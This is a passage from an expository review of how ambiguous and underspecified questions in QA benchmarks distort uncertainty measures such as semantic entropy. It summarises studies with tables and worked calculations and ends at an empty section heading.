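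A model can respond to an ambiguous question by asking the user to clarify it. *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) pairs each of 5,653 ambiguous questions with a clarifying question. InstructGPT drafted the clarifying questions, and people corrected them where necessary.

Clarification doesn't help when a question is already clear but has many answers, as with "What are the renewable energy sources?" *MAQA* (Yang, Yoo and Lee, 2024) introduces a dataset of 2,042 such questions, which ask for the complete list of answers. For 592 of them, the researchers took questions with more than one answer from Natural Questions. They used GPT-4 Turbo to discard or rewrite any that called for a single answer and to remove ambiguous ones, then checked the rest by hand. One question asks for the judges of the first season of *Britain's Got Talent* in 2007, of whom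 there were three. The researchers also added 50 questions with more than ten answers each, such as the members of the Commonwealth of Nations.

The other 1,400 questions test reasoning more than recall. Of these, 400 are mathematical problems that several numbers satisfy. In each of the other 1,000, the model is given 5 to 15 yes-or-no questions and must pick out those whose answer is "yes". Fewer than a third of MAQA's questions therefore resemble the factual questions in other benchmarks, and an average over the whole dataset mostly reflects performance on the reasoning tasks.

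EverGreenQA focuses on whether the answer to a question changes over time. Questions on which sources conflict have received less attention, partly because datasets such as SimpleQA are designed to exclude them.

### How many benchmark questions are underspecified

AmbigQA covers only one source of questions. In *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026) used a language model as a classifier to compare four datasets. They randomly sampled 1,000 questions each from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA (whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article). They also used all 824 questions in FRAMES, which require several steps of reasoning.

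To choose the classifier, they tested ten openly available models on 855 questions that earlier researchers had labelled, about half of them as underspecified. Qwen3 4B, one of the smaller models, agreed with the labels 71% of the time, and no other model did better. It agreed 77% of the time on a separate set of 150 questions whose labels a linguistics expert had checked. Guessing would give about 50%.

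This classifier marked 15.9% of the TriviaQA questions and 53.4% of the FRAMES questions as underspecified, with Natural Questions and HotpotQA in between. Huang and colleagues give a wider range, from 16% to over 60%, in the version of the study published in July 2026. In an earlier experiment, Huang (2025, *Who won the last elections?*) used the same model with a prompt that described the types of underspecification. The model marked 30.0% of Natural Questions, 39.4% of HotpotQA and only 9.8% of TriviaQA. With samples of 1,000 questions, the gap between the two TriviaQA figures is too large to be chance, so much of it probably comes from the prompt.

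All of these estimates put TriviaQA lowest, as one would expect from the extra clues in quiz questions.

### Why the estimates differ

The estimates depend on what counts as ambiguous. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) calls a question ambiguous only if its valid answers can't all be true under one reading. "What is the capital of Georgia?" is ambiguous, because Tbilisi and Atlanta are correct under different readings of "Georgia". "Where is the Colosseum?" is not, because Rome, Italy and Europe are all true at once. The fire triangle question isn't ambiguous either, although it has three valid answers.

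AmbigQA's annotators used a looser standard. They marked "Where is the oldest bristlecone pine tree located?" as ambiguous because the answer could be a peak, a state or a country. When Lee and colleagues relabelled 1,679 AmbigQA questions under a stricter rule, they found 414 ambiguous (25%) and reclassified as unambiguous another 206 that earlier methods had flagged. The stricter rule therefore removed about a third of the 620 questions that had counted as ambiguous. Those 620 were 37% of the sample, well below the "over half" that Min and colleagues reported, so the sample probably had a smaller share of ambiguous questions than the whole dataset, and the 25% is not a corrected figure for that dataset.

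Another choice is how much weight to give unlikely readings. Nahum and colleagues ask whose face is on the ten-dollar bill. Canada and Australia have ten-dollar bills too, but most people who ask mean the American one. If all three readings were equally likely, the entropy over readings would be 1.10. If the American reading had a probability of 0.9 and the others 0.05 each, the entropy would be 0.39. An annotator who lists every possible reading in effect treats them as equally likely.

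Organisers of a 2020 contest on Natural Questions met this problem when people graded the answers. *NeurIPS 2020 EfficientQA Competition* reports that accepting any reading the words allowed meant accepting many answers that the person asking probably did not want. Some ambiguities make no difference to the answer. For example, the world's tallest building may be the same whether one measures to the tip or to the highest occupied floor.

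### Whether the classifier overcounts

The classifier sometimes flags questions that people find clear. In Huang's examples, the classifier with the simpler prompt flagged a request to say which continent each of five cities is in, because Istanbul lies on two, and a request for the states in the northeast region of the United States, because the region has no formal boundary. Adding descriptions of the types of underspecification to the prompt fixed both mistakes but introduced others. With that prompt, the classifier flagged a request for a joke about a bird native to Antarctica, on the mistaken grounds that no such birds exist. It also failed to flag some unclear questions, such as "How many times have the warriors won the finals?", because it assumed the question was about the basketball team.

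The classifier couldn't answer the joke about the Antarctic bird, so it wrongly treated the question as faulty. The same error may have inflated the figure for FRAMES, where questions identify people and events indirectly. One question is who developed the first effective vaccine against the disease that killed the father of a Hungarian composer born in 1811. A small model that can't identify the disease could easily classify the question as unclear.

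The classifier can reach the right verdict through faulty reasoning. TriviaQA includes a question about which month came second in the Roman calendar, with April as the reference answer. The classifier correctly labeled the question underspecified, since the early calendar began in March and a later one in January, but its reasoning was that if March came first, February came second.

A modest rate of false alarms can account for much of a low estimate. Suppose 10% of a dataset's questions are truly underspecified, and the classifier catches 77% of those but also flags 10% of the clear ones. It would mark 16.7% of the questions as underspecified, close to the figure for TriviaQA, and more than half of those would be clear:

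$$0.10 \times 0.77 + 0.90 \times 0.10 = 0.077 + 0.090 = 0.167$$

The test on 150 questions can't show how often this happens, because the classifier's error rate depends on the kind of question. The classifier wrongly flagged 23% of the clear questions in that test, but it flagged less than 23% of all questions in TriviaQA. The ranking of datasets is therefore more reliable than the percentages. To estimate the true percentages, people would need to check a sample of flagged and unflagged questions from each dataset.

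### Rewriting the questions

GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash both did worse on the questions marked as underspecified. To test whether unclear wording was the cause, Huang and colleagues had each model rewrite these questions for the other to answer. The rewriting model saw the reference answer and the classifier's reasoning, and had to write a question to which the reference was the undisputed answer. The table shows average percentage scores before and after rewriting, measured by token F1 and by a language-model judge.

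| Dataset | GPT-4o, F1 | GPT-4o, judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash, F1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 37.0 → 57.3 | 58.0 → 73.4 | 38.8 → 50.0 | 54.9 → 68.1 |
| HotpotQA | 34.6 → 51.8 | 42.2 → 61.3 | 41.2 → 50.6 | 45.3 → 60.5 |
| TriviaQA | 75.8 → 83.6 | 84.3 → 92.8 | 76.0 → 74.4 | 84.3 → 87.6 |
| FRAMES | 24.4 → 41.6 | 27.2 → 51.5 | 37.1 → 46.5 | 42.0 → 54.6 |

Every score rose by 3 to 24 points, according to the judge's verdicts. If clearer wording accounted for the whole gain, underspecified questions would lower GPT-4o's overall score by about 13 points on FRAMES ($0.534 \times 24.3$) but by only about 1.4 points on TriviaQA ($0.159 \times 8.5$).

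Huang and colleagues conclude that many apparent failures come from the questions instead of the models, but they also describe the experiment as an upper bound. That caution is warranted because some of the rewrites also make the questions easier. One FRAMES question asks who was King of Siam during the sixth deadliest single-day terrorist attack in American history. The rewritten version names the Bath School bombing and gives its date, so the model no longer has to identify the attack. A HotpotQA question asks what "colloquial umbrella" covers Rutgers and many Ivy League schools, and the answer is "colonial colleges". The rewritten version mentions that the schools date from the colonial period, which nearly gives the answer away.

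In other cases the rewriter changed the question to suit a doubtful reference. One question asked for the richest club in the championship. The reference answer is Manchester City, and GPT-4o answered Leicester City. The Championship is England's second division, where Leicester has recently played and Manchester City has not. The rewritten question asks about the Premier League, which makes the reference correct.

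Some of the improvement therefore comes from clearer wording, some from hints and some from repaired references. Rewriting the clear questions in the same way would help separate these effects, because any gain on those couldn't come from removing an ambiguity. *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026) supports the general finding for questions about images. It collected 653 real questions from Korean online communities and wrote an explicit version of each, and models scored 8 to 22 points higher on the explicit versions.

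### What happens to the uncertainty scores

One TriviaQA question is who wrote the piece known as "The Wedding March" or "Here Comes the Bride". These are different pieces, the first by Mendelssohn and the second by Wagner, but the reference answer lists only Mendelssohn. When Gemini 2.5 Flash answered Wagner, the grader marked it wrong. The table shows how a semantic entropy test would treat four possible results, each with ten sampled answers.

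| Sampled answers | Answer graded | Correctness label | Semantic entropy | Recorded as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Mendelssohn | Mendelssohn | correct | 0 | sure and right |
| 10 Wagner | Wagner | incorrect | 0 | sure and wrong |
| 5 Mendelssohn, 5 Wagner | Mendelssohn | correct | 0.69 | unsure and right |
| 5 Mendelssohn, 5 Wagner | Wagner | incorrect | 0.69 | unsure and wrong |

A model that consistently answers "Wagner" is giving a valid answer, but the test counts it as a confident mistake. If the model had stated 95% confidence, this one answer would add 0.90 to the sum of squared errors in its Brier score, close to the maximum of 1. A model that divides its answers between the two composers may know the most about the music, but it appears unsure. If its graded answer is "Wagner", the uncertainty method is credited with detecting an error, although the answer is valid.

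Adding Wagner to the accepted answers would correct the labels but leave the entropy unchanged. If a model answers the fire triangle question with heat four times, fuel three times and oxygen three times, and the reference includes all three, every answer is correct. The semantic entropy is still 1.09, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three different answers.

### Whether models recognise ambiguity

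If a model could recognise an ambiguous question, it could ask for clarification, and a researcher could set such questions aside. In 2023 Cole and colleagues studied when a model should answer a question that may be ambiguous and when it should abstain. Lee and colleagues cite that work as an example of a common approach, treating variety among a model's answers as a sign of ambiguity. They object that answers also vary when a model is making them up, or when it describes the same fact in several ways, as with the Colosseum.

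Asking a model directly whether a question is ambiguous has not worked well. *Ambiguity Detection and Uncertainty Calibration for Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Shi, Castellucci and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier attempts to do this mostly did no better than guessing. The paper's own method, which trains a small classifier on a model's varied answers, detected ambiguity with up to 70.8% accuracy.

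Nahum and colleagues prompt a model to list possible clarifications of a question, without generating answers. They then group the clarifications that have the same meaning and compute the entropy over the groups. This method separated ambiguous inputs from clear ones with an average AUROC of 0.633 across three benchmarks, including AmbigQA, compared with 0.609 for methods that also generate answers. Both figures are only modestly above the 0.5 expected by chance.

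Imperfect labels may account for part of this weak performance. Suppose a third of the questions labelled ambiguous are really clear, roughly the share that Lee and colleagues reclassified, and all the other labels are right. If these errors are unrelated to the detector's scores, the formula for random grading errors turns a true AUROC of 0.70 into 0.63:

$$0.5 + 0.67 \times (0.70 - 0.5) \approx 0.63$$

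Tang and colleagues try to identify which readings of a question a model knows. The model lists possible answers, writes a clarified question for each, then answers each clarified question several times. They keep an answer only if the model reliably gives it again. For example, they keep "Holloway" if the model can write a question that specifies the 1967 *Jungle Book* and then reliably answers "Holloway" to it. The method recovered the valid answers best in seven of twelve combinations of model and dataset. The number of answers it recovers can also help decide whether the model should answer, ask for clarification or abstain.

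Models don't always act on ambiguity they can recognise. Tang and colleagues cite Su and Cardie's finding that models often identify a question as ambiguous when asked, but simply answer it in ordinary use. Search agents have a similar weakness. The Decoder describes DiscoBench, which gives agents ambiguous questions and a simulated user who provides a clue if they ask a useful follow-up question. The test covered eleven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, which newer models have since overtaken. Even the large models scored below 50%.

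People also struggle to agree on what an unclear question means. *No Questions are Stupid, but some are Poorly Posed* (2025) compared replies on a Reddit forum with those of language models. People tended to settle on one reading through discussion, while models tried to cover many. Covering several readings can be sensible when the model can't consult the user, but it earns no credit under grading instructions like those for SimpleQA Verified, which require the model to settle on one answer.

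## How ambiguity breaks the link between uncertainty and error

Semantic entropy uses disagreement among a model's sampled answers as a sign of error. But a model that knows several valid answers to a question will also give different answers. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2026) works out when disagreement is a reliable sign of error.

They assume that every question has a true distribution over answers, $p^*$. If a question has one right answer, that answer has a probability of 1. If it has two equally good answers, each has 0.5. The model has its own distribution, $p$, which researchers estimate from sampled answers, as they do for semantic entropy. The total uncertainty then has two parts:

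$$-\sum_y p^*(y)\log p(y) \;=\; \underbrace{H(p^*)}_{\text{answer ambiguity}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_y p^*(y)\log\frac{p^*(y)}{p(y)}}_{\text{knowledge error}}$$

The ambiguity term is the entropy of the true distribution, so it depends only on the question. The other term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero only if the model's probabilities match the true ones. Tomov and colleagues use it to measure knowledge uncertainty. "Knowledge error" is a plainer name, because the divergence measures how wrong the model's probabilities are, not how unsure the model is.

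### Questions with one right answer

When a question has a single right answer $y^*$, the ambiguity term is zero and the knowledge error is $-\log p(y^*)$. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 has an error of 0.11, and one that gives it 0.1 has an error of 2.30.

In this case, widely spread answers always mean error. Suppose there are three candidate answers and the entropy is 1.0. Then no answer, including the right one, can have a probability above about 0.55, so the knowledge error is at least 0.60, however good the model is in general.

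Concentrated answers are usually a good sign, but a model can be nearly certain of a falsehood. The model's average knowledge error limits how often this can happen. Suppose the average is 0.3, and on 80% of questions the entropy is at most 0.325, so one answer has a probability of at least 0.9. If that answer is wrong, the right one has a probability of at most 0.1, and the knowledge error is at least 2.30. An average of 0.3 allows such mistakes on at most 13% of all questions (0.3 / 2.30), or 16% of the confident ones, so at least 84% of the confident answers are right.

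If the average error were 2, the same calculation would guarantee nothing. Low entropy is reassuring only if the model is usually right on that kind of question, which is why stable false beliefs make entropy a much less reliable sign of error on hard datasets.

### Questions with several valid answers

Neither argument works once a question can have more than one valid answer. The table compares two models on a question with two candidate answers, A and B.

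| Model's probabilities for A and B | What is true | Entropy of the model's answers | Answer ambiguity | Knowledge error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | Only A is right | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | A and B are equally valid | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | Only A is right | 0.06 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | A and B are equally valid | 0.06 | 0.69 | 1.61 |

A model that splits its answers evenly between A and B has a knowledge error of log 2, or 0.69, if only one answer is right. If both are equally valid, it has no error, because its probabilities are correct. Its entropy is the same in both cases. A model that nearly always answers A has almost no error if only A is right, but a large error if B is equally valid.

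Tomov and colleagues prove that this problem is general. For any distribution a model gives over $K$ possible answers, the knowledge error is zero if the true distribution is identical, but at least $\log K$ if the only right answer is the one to which the model gives the lowest probability. No measure calculated from the model's answer distribution alone can distinguish these cases, so drawing more samples or grouping them better won't help.

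Comparing several models doesn't solve the problem either. A common measure of their disagreement is mutual information, which is the entropy of the models' averaged distribution minus the average of their individual entropies. If a question has one right answer, models that confidently disagree can't all be right. But if three answers are equally valid and each of three models is certain of a different one, mutual information reaches its maximum of log 3, or about 1.10, even though the averaged distribution correctly gives each answer a probability of one third.

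The difficulty comes from not knowing how ambiguous a question is. If researchers knew that all the candidate answers were equally valid, they could calculate the knowledge error exactly. Low entropy would then indicate error, because it would mean the model was giving some valid answers too little probability.

### Measuring the effect

To test this on real questions, Tomov and colleagues needed a true distribution of answers for each one. They took questions from MAQA and AmbigQA and had GPT-4.1 mini reword each to ask for a single answer. They then searched 65 million passages of English Wikipedia for those containing both a keyword from the question and one of its valid answers. Another model checked whether each passage stated the fact. They used each answer's share of the supporting passages as its true probability.

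For the question about the three parts of the fire triangle, the counts were 31 for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen, which gives probabilities of 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29. For the question about a princess in the film *Frozen*, Elsa had 188 passages and Anna had 91, which gives 0.67 and 0.33. The team dropped any question with a valid answer that had a count of zero, which left 468 questions from MAQA and 2,553 from AmbigQA.

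The experiments covered three open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, each in a base version and a version trained to follow instructions. The score is the probability that, of two questions, the one with the higher estimated uncertainty also has the higher knowledge error. Like AUROC, it is 0.5 for a method that does no better than chance. The table gives the range across the six models. TriviaQA represents questions with one right answer.

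| Method | TriviaQA | MAQA questions | AmbigQA questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Probability of the likeliest answer | 0.69–0.79 | 0.49–0.56 | 0.56–0.64 |
| Iterative prompting | 0.69–0.90 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.56–0.66 |
| Probe of internal states (small neural network) | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |
| Disagreement among three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

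Iterative prompting was designed for questions with several answers. It adds a possible answer to the prompt and measures how much the model's own answer changes, on the theory that the addition won't change the answer if the model has learned the facts. It did about as badly as the other methods. Probes also did poorly, although the proof doesn't cover them because they use more than the distribution of answers.

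Tomov and colleagues describe these results as close to random. That is fair for MAQA but too harsh for AmbigQA, where several scores are well above 0.6. AmbigQA questions are less ambiguous on average (an entropy of 0.64, compared with 1.11 for MAQA), and many have one dominant answer. Among the most ambiguous questions, several methods scored below 0.5, which means that higher estimated uncertainty went with lower knowledge error.

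The problem was worse in larger models. Across four sizes of Gemma 3, from 1 to 27 billion parameters, semantic entropy's score rose from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA but fell from 0.69 to 0.52 on the MAQA questions. A small model often has learned none of the valid answers, so its guesses vary and high entropy still indicates ignorance. A large model's answers may vary because it has learned several valid ones. If the trend continues, results from small models will understate the effect of ambiguity on the models people use most.

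### Whether the knowledge error is the right target

The proof holds for any true distribution, but the measurements depend on using Wikipedia to estimate it. A count of passages measures how often people write about a fact, not how good an answer it is. For example, Elsa and Anna are equally correct as the name of a princess in *Frozen*, however often each is mentioned.

The table shows how four hypothetical models would do on that question. Its knowledge errors are calculated using Tomov and colleagues' rule that any valid answer missing from the samples gets a probability of 0.01.

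| Model's answers | Semantic entropy | Knowledge error | Answers a user would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsa 67%, Anna 33% | 0.63 | 0 | 100% |
| Always Elsa | 0 | 0.89 | 100% |
| Always Anna | 0 | 2.45 | 100% |
| Elsa 40%, Anna 20%, a wrong name 40% | 1.05 | 0.51 | 60% |

The model that gives a wrong name 40% of the time has a smaller knowledge error than one that always correctly answers "Elsa". That ranking is backwards for someone who asked for one name. Entropy is a better guide here, since the only model that makes mistakes has the highest entropy.

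This matters most for models trained to follow instructions. Tomov and colleagues found that these models usually gave the same answer every time, even to questions with several valid answers. They count this as a failure to represent the true distribution, but they had asked for one answer in a word or phrase, and a chatbot that reliably gives a valid answer has done what the user wanted.

Tomov and colleagues checked their counts against two other text collections. These gave similar distributions, and the methods scored about as badly against them. Allowing for random error in the counts lowered the scores further. These checks show that the counts are stable, but not that a good model should reproduce them. The team acknowledges that nobody has shown that models approach these frequencies as their training data grow.

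If any valid answer counts as correct, high entropy is still hard to interpret, because the model may be choosing among several valid answers or guessing. But low entropy is again evidence of a correct answer, as it is for questions with one right answer. A model that is usually right and keeps giving the same answer is probably giving a valid one.

### Asking for the whole list

The earlier MAQA study reached a more hopeful conclusion. Yang and colleagues asked models to list every valid answer and measured success by precision, the share of the listed answers that were correct. Leaving out a valid answer therefore did not lower a model's score. The table shows average AUROCs for factual questions. The two methods based on token probabilities were tested on six open models, and the other two on five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

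| Method | Questions with one answer | Questions that ask for a list |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the first token of each answer | 0.749 | 0.682 |
| Highest probability for that token | 0.686 | 0.627 |
| Agreement among five responses | 0.810 | 0.788 |
| Stated confidence | 0.652 | 0.619 |

Every method did worse on lists, but the one based on agreement among responses lost only 0.02, largely because a question that asks for all the judges of a talent show has one complete answer. A model that knows all the judges should name the same people each time, so differences between its lists suggest missing knowledge. If the question asked for just one judge, a model that knew them all could name a different one each time.

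The token probabilities were affected more because the model has to choose which valid answer to list first. Yang and colleagues found that the highest token probability fell as the number of valid answers grew, while the combined probability of the top five tokens stayed about the same, so the model was spreading probability over a few candidates. When the researchers asked the model to list the most likely answers first, AUROC rose, especially for questions with many valid answers.

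On AmbigQA, Llama 3 8B's agreement score was 0.823 for clear questions and 0.825 for ambiguous ones. Models usually answered just one reading of an ambiguous question, which was not penalized because an answer to any listed reading counted as correct.

The results of Tomov and colleagues and of Yang and colleagues are compatible because they answer different questions. Tomov and colleagues tested whether uncertainty reveals how far a model's probabilities are from the frequencies in a body of text, while Yang and colleagues tested whether it reveals false items in a list. Neither study measured how well uncertainty predicts that a single answer will be wrong, which most benchmarks test.

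### Inflated and deflated uncertainty

Goloburda and colleagues come closer to that by comparing versions of the same question. Yang and colleagues used different questions for the two settings, so some of the differences they found may reflect how hard the questions were. Goloburda and colleagues started with 592 MAQA questions and had GPT-5 write three versions of each. People checked the versions and often corrected them, and the researchers kept the 539 sets in which all three passed.

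One version of a question has a single right answer. Another has several and accepts any of them, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third leaves out essential information. In an example from GPT-5's instructions, a question about a language spoken in the Jammu region of India becomes a question about a language spoken in "that region".

GPT-5 also graded the answers. For the version with several valid answers, it accepted any answer on the list. For the underspecified version, it accepted only a request for clarification or a refusal to answer. The researchers mixed the underspecified questions with the single-answer ones because a good method should be confident about right answers and unsure about wrong answers and underspecified questions. The table shows the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) for four of the 16 methods, averaged over five models.

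| Method | One right answer | Several valid answers | One right answer, mixed with underspecified | All three versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Sequence probability | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

All 16 methods got worse in every setting with ambiguity. Semantic density, which measures how close the sampled answers are in meaning to the model's main answer, was the best method on questions with one valid answer but not on questions with several.

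The two kinds of ambiguity cause opposite errors. When a question has several valid answers, measured uncertainty is too high. If a model divides its probability equally among $N$ valid answers, each has probability $1/N$, and the uncertainty measured by sequence probability is $\log N$. That is 0.69 for two answers and 2.30 for ten, even if the model knows them all. Sampling methods have the same problem because the samples disagree, so both approaches make correct answers look as uncertain as mistakes.

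When a question is underspecified, the model picks one reading, or gives a generic answer that suits several, and repeats it. Its uncertainty is then lower than for ordinary wrong answers, so the method misses the problem. The five models asked for clarification on between 0% and 3.5% of these questions. But the prompt discouraged them from asking by requiring only the answer, in one sentence, with no extra text, so these rates are weak evidence of how often a chatbot would ask in an ordinary conversation.

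Yang and colleagues counted choosing one reading of an unclear question as success in their AmbigQA test, while this test counted it as failure. That difference helps explain why ambiguity hardly affected AUROC in the first study and clearly lowered PRR in the second. The two tests also cover different kinds of unclear question, since the missing context is more obvious in "that region" than in most AmbigQA search queries.

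### Which models account for the drop

The averages hide large differences between models. The table shows semantic entropy's PRR and each model's accuracy on the two versions of the questions that can be answered.

| Model | PRR, one right answer | PRR, several valid answers | Accuracy, one right answer | Accuracy, several valid answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.611 | 0.640 | 68.6% | 76.3% |
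| Gemma 3 12B | 0.605 | 0.484 | 69.0% | 76.6% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.533 | 0.530 | 64.7% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.743 | 0.237 | 88.5% | 84.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.454 | 0.252 | 94.8% | 91.8% |

Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1, the two most accurate models, account for almost 90% of the average drop. Two of the three smaller models hardly changed. This fits the pattern Tomov and colleagues found across Gemma models of different sizes, since a stronger model is more likely to know several valid answers and switch between them.

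However, part of the drop may come from grading. Naming any one of several valid answers should be easier than naming a particular one. The smaller models did get more of these questions right, but the two strongest models got fewer right. The single-answer versions contain extra clues, which may have helped the strong models more. The strong models may also have given valid answers that were missing from the lists. If 3% of GPT-4.1's 539 answers were like this, they would account for 16 of its 44 apparent errors, enough to lower the PRR of even a good method considerably.

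Stated confidence also predicted errors less well when questions had several valid answers. GPT-4.1's PRR for stated confidence fell from 0.855 to 0.295, and Llama 3.3 70B's fell from 0.764 to 0.076. Probability being split among valid answers can't easily explain this, because the method shows the model its own answer and asks how likely it is to be correct. If the model knows that answer is valid, the existence of other valid answers shouldn't lower its confidence. Valid answers missing from the reference list would explain the fall, but so would overconfidence on questions that seem easy. Someone would need to check the rejected answers by hand to tell which explanation is right.

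On the mixture with underspecified questions, stated confidence was the best of the 16 methods for Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 14B. Both models almost always answered the underspecified questions but tended to report lower confidence afterwards. They may have detected that information was missing even though they didn't ask for it.

### Using ambiguity to predict errors

If ambiguity changes what an uncertainty score means, knowing which questions are ambiguous should make the score more useful. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, tested this with small neural networks that predict whether an answer is wrong from one or more uncertainty scores. One design uses two networks, $E_u$ for clear questions and $E_a$ for ambiguous ones, and combines their predictions:

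$$\hat{c} = (1-a)\,E_u(x) + a\,E_a(x)$$

Here $x$ stands for the uncertainty scores, and $a$ is either a stored label (0 for clear, 1 for ambiguous) or a classifier's estimate of the probability that the question is ambiguous. People provided the stored labels for AmbigQA, and a language model provided them for TriviaQA. The table gives PRRs for Qwen3 14B.

| Dataset | Uncertainty scores used | No ambiguity information | Predicted ambiguity | Stored label |
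|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Semantic entropy | 0.641 | 0.759 | 0.673 |
| TriviaQA | Iterative prompting | 0.204 | 0.568 | 0.196 |
| TriviaQA | All six scores | 0.787 | 0.795 | 0.788 |
| AmbigQA | Semantic entropy | 0.421 | 0.513 | 0.471 |
| AmbigQA | All six scores | 0.555 | 0.571 | 0.575 |

Accounting for predicted ambiguity raised semantic entropy's PRR on TriviaQA by 0.118, although researchers usually treat TriviaQA as unambiguous. An alternative design that adjusts the predicted error up or down according to ambiguity gave nearly the same result for semantic entropy and a PRR of 0.813 for all six scores together.

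Oddly, the predictions helped more than the labels they were trained to imitate, even though the classifier was weak, with an AUROC of about 0.62 on TriviaQA. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a probability carries more information than a yes-or-no label because questions can be ambiguous to different degrees. But the classifier may also supply information about errors that has little to do with ambiguity, since it can draw on clues that a single uncertainty score lacks, such as how the sampled answers group by meaning. For iterative prompting, predicted ambiguity nearly tripled the PRR while the stored labels didn't improve it, which supports this explanation.

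The paper's example about *Pac-Man* raises the same doubt. The number of levels in the game could be 256 in total or 21 before the difficulty stops increasing. The network estimated a 73.8% chance of error using semantic entropy alone, and almost zero when it also used predicted ambiguity. Yet the classifier gave this question only a 0.53 probability of being ambiguous, compared with 0.44 for a clear question about the number of lines in a sonnet.

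The TriviaQA labels are also doubtful. Qwen3 14B correctly answered 71.9% of all questions, 75.9% of those labelled clear and 67.5% of those labelled ambiguous. These figures imply that about 48% of the questions were labelled ambiguous, three times the 16% mentioned in the paper. Many of these questions were probably hard rather than ambiguous.

A fairer test gives the network all six uncertainty scores and the human labels from AmbigQA. Adding the labels then raised PRR for all five models, by 0.005 to 0.030. Knowing that a question is ambiguous does seem to help, but much less than one would think from the largest gains. Even the smaller gains may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose their settings on the same questions they used to report results.

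On a third dataset, of yes-or-no questions with conflicting evidence, the stored labels raised the PRR with all six scores from 0.499 to 0.967. This increase came from the grading, which counted both "yes" and "no" as correct when the evidence conflicted, so the label identified answers that couldn't be wrong.

### Estimating ambiguity without the answers

In practice nobody supplies ambiguity labels, so a system has to estimate them. It can write several clarified versions of a question, have the model answer each, and treat disagreement between the answers as a sign of ambiguity. This method uses more than the answers to the original question, so the proof by Tomov and colleagues doesn't rule it out.

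Nahum and colleagues show that a model's missing knowledge can still distort the estimate of ambiguity. A model that can't tell two readings of a question apart may give the same guess for both, which hides the ambiguity. A model may also answer two clarified versions differently even though they mean the same thing, which makes the question look ambiguous when it isn't. To test this, they kept the clarified questions fixed and had a smaller model from the same family answer them. On AmbigQA, the AUROC for detecting ambiguous questions fell by up to 0.042.

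This is why their own method measures only the variety of the clarifications. On the three benchmarks they used, this cut the text the models had to write by a factor of 4 to 26, and the method's ambiguity scores were usually less correlated with estimates of missing knowledge. But the method detects only different readings of a question. A request for one part of the fire triangle has a single reading and three valid answers, so it would count as unambiguous. A model that knows all three answers would still have high semantic entropy, which would be misread as doubt.

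## How results depend on which questions are asked

A benchmark can give misleading results about a model's confidence because of how its developers chose the questions, even if the questions are clear, the reference answers are correct and the grader is perfect. Developers want benchmarks that are hard for current models, so they often keep the questions that models get wrong. This can make a model look overconfident when it isn't.

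### Selecting questions by failure

Suppose a model is 80% sure of each of 100 answers and gets 80 right, so it is perfectly calibrated. A researcher then removes 40 of the questions it answered correctly because they seem too easy. Of the 60 answers left, 40 are right and 20 are wrong. The model's confidence in them is still 80%, but its accuracy is now 67%.

If a filter removes a share $r$ of the right answers that a calibrated model gave with confidence $q$, its accuracy on the remaining questions is

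$$\frac{q(1-r)}{1-qr}$$

When a filter removes half of the right answers, accuracy falls from 50% to 33% for answers given at 50% confidence, and from 99% to 98% for answers given at 99%. Removing wrong answers raises accuracy. If the researcher had dropped 10 of the 20 wrong answers, the model would have been right 89% of the time and looked underconfident.

Filtering affects AUROC less. If the filter removes right answers at random, the expected AUROC stays the same, because the remaining right answers are still a fair sample. But a filter for difficulty tends to remove the answers with the highest confidence. In the six-answer example, removing the question behind A, the right answer with the highest confidence, lowers AUROC from 0.89 to 0.83.

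Filtering questions by a different model's errors can be harmless, depending on how often the two models fail on the same questions. For example, a second model might also get 80 of the 100 questions right, and the researcher might keep only the 20 it gets wrong.

| Overlap between the two models' errors | Kept questions that the first model gets right | Its accuracy at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|
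| They miss the same 20 questions | 0 | 0% |
| They share 10 errors | 10 | 50% |
| Their errors are unrelated, so they share 4 | 16 | 80% |

Different models' errors are related. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models whether they could answer each question before trying it. On factual questions, a single scale of difficulty explained most of the variation in their replies, and the models differed mainly in how hard a question had to be before they said no. Their performance also followed a few shared patterns. Filtering questions by another model's errors therefore affects a model's results less than filtering by its own errors, but still considerably.

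Moran and Whiting also found that the link between confidence and success collapsed when they removed the questions on which all the models agreed. Much of the apparent self-knowledge on a mixed benchmark may come from telling trivial questions from impossible ones. The same model would have a lower AUROC on a benchmark that excluded both kinds. Kadavath and colleagues had found that a model has a small advantage in judging its own knowledge, but Moran and Whiting found that one model's self-assessment matched another's performance about as well as its own. However, they collected only a yes or no for each question, which could hide small differences that a percentage would reveal.

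### The same dispute about people

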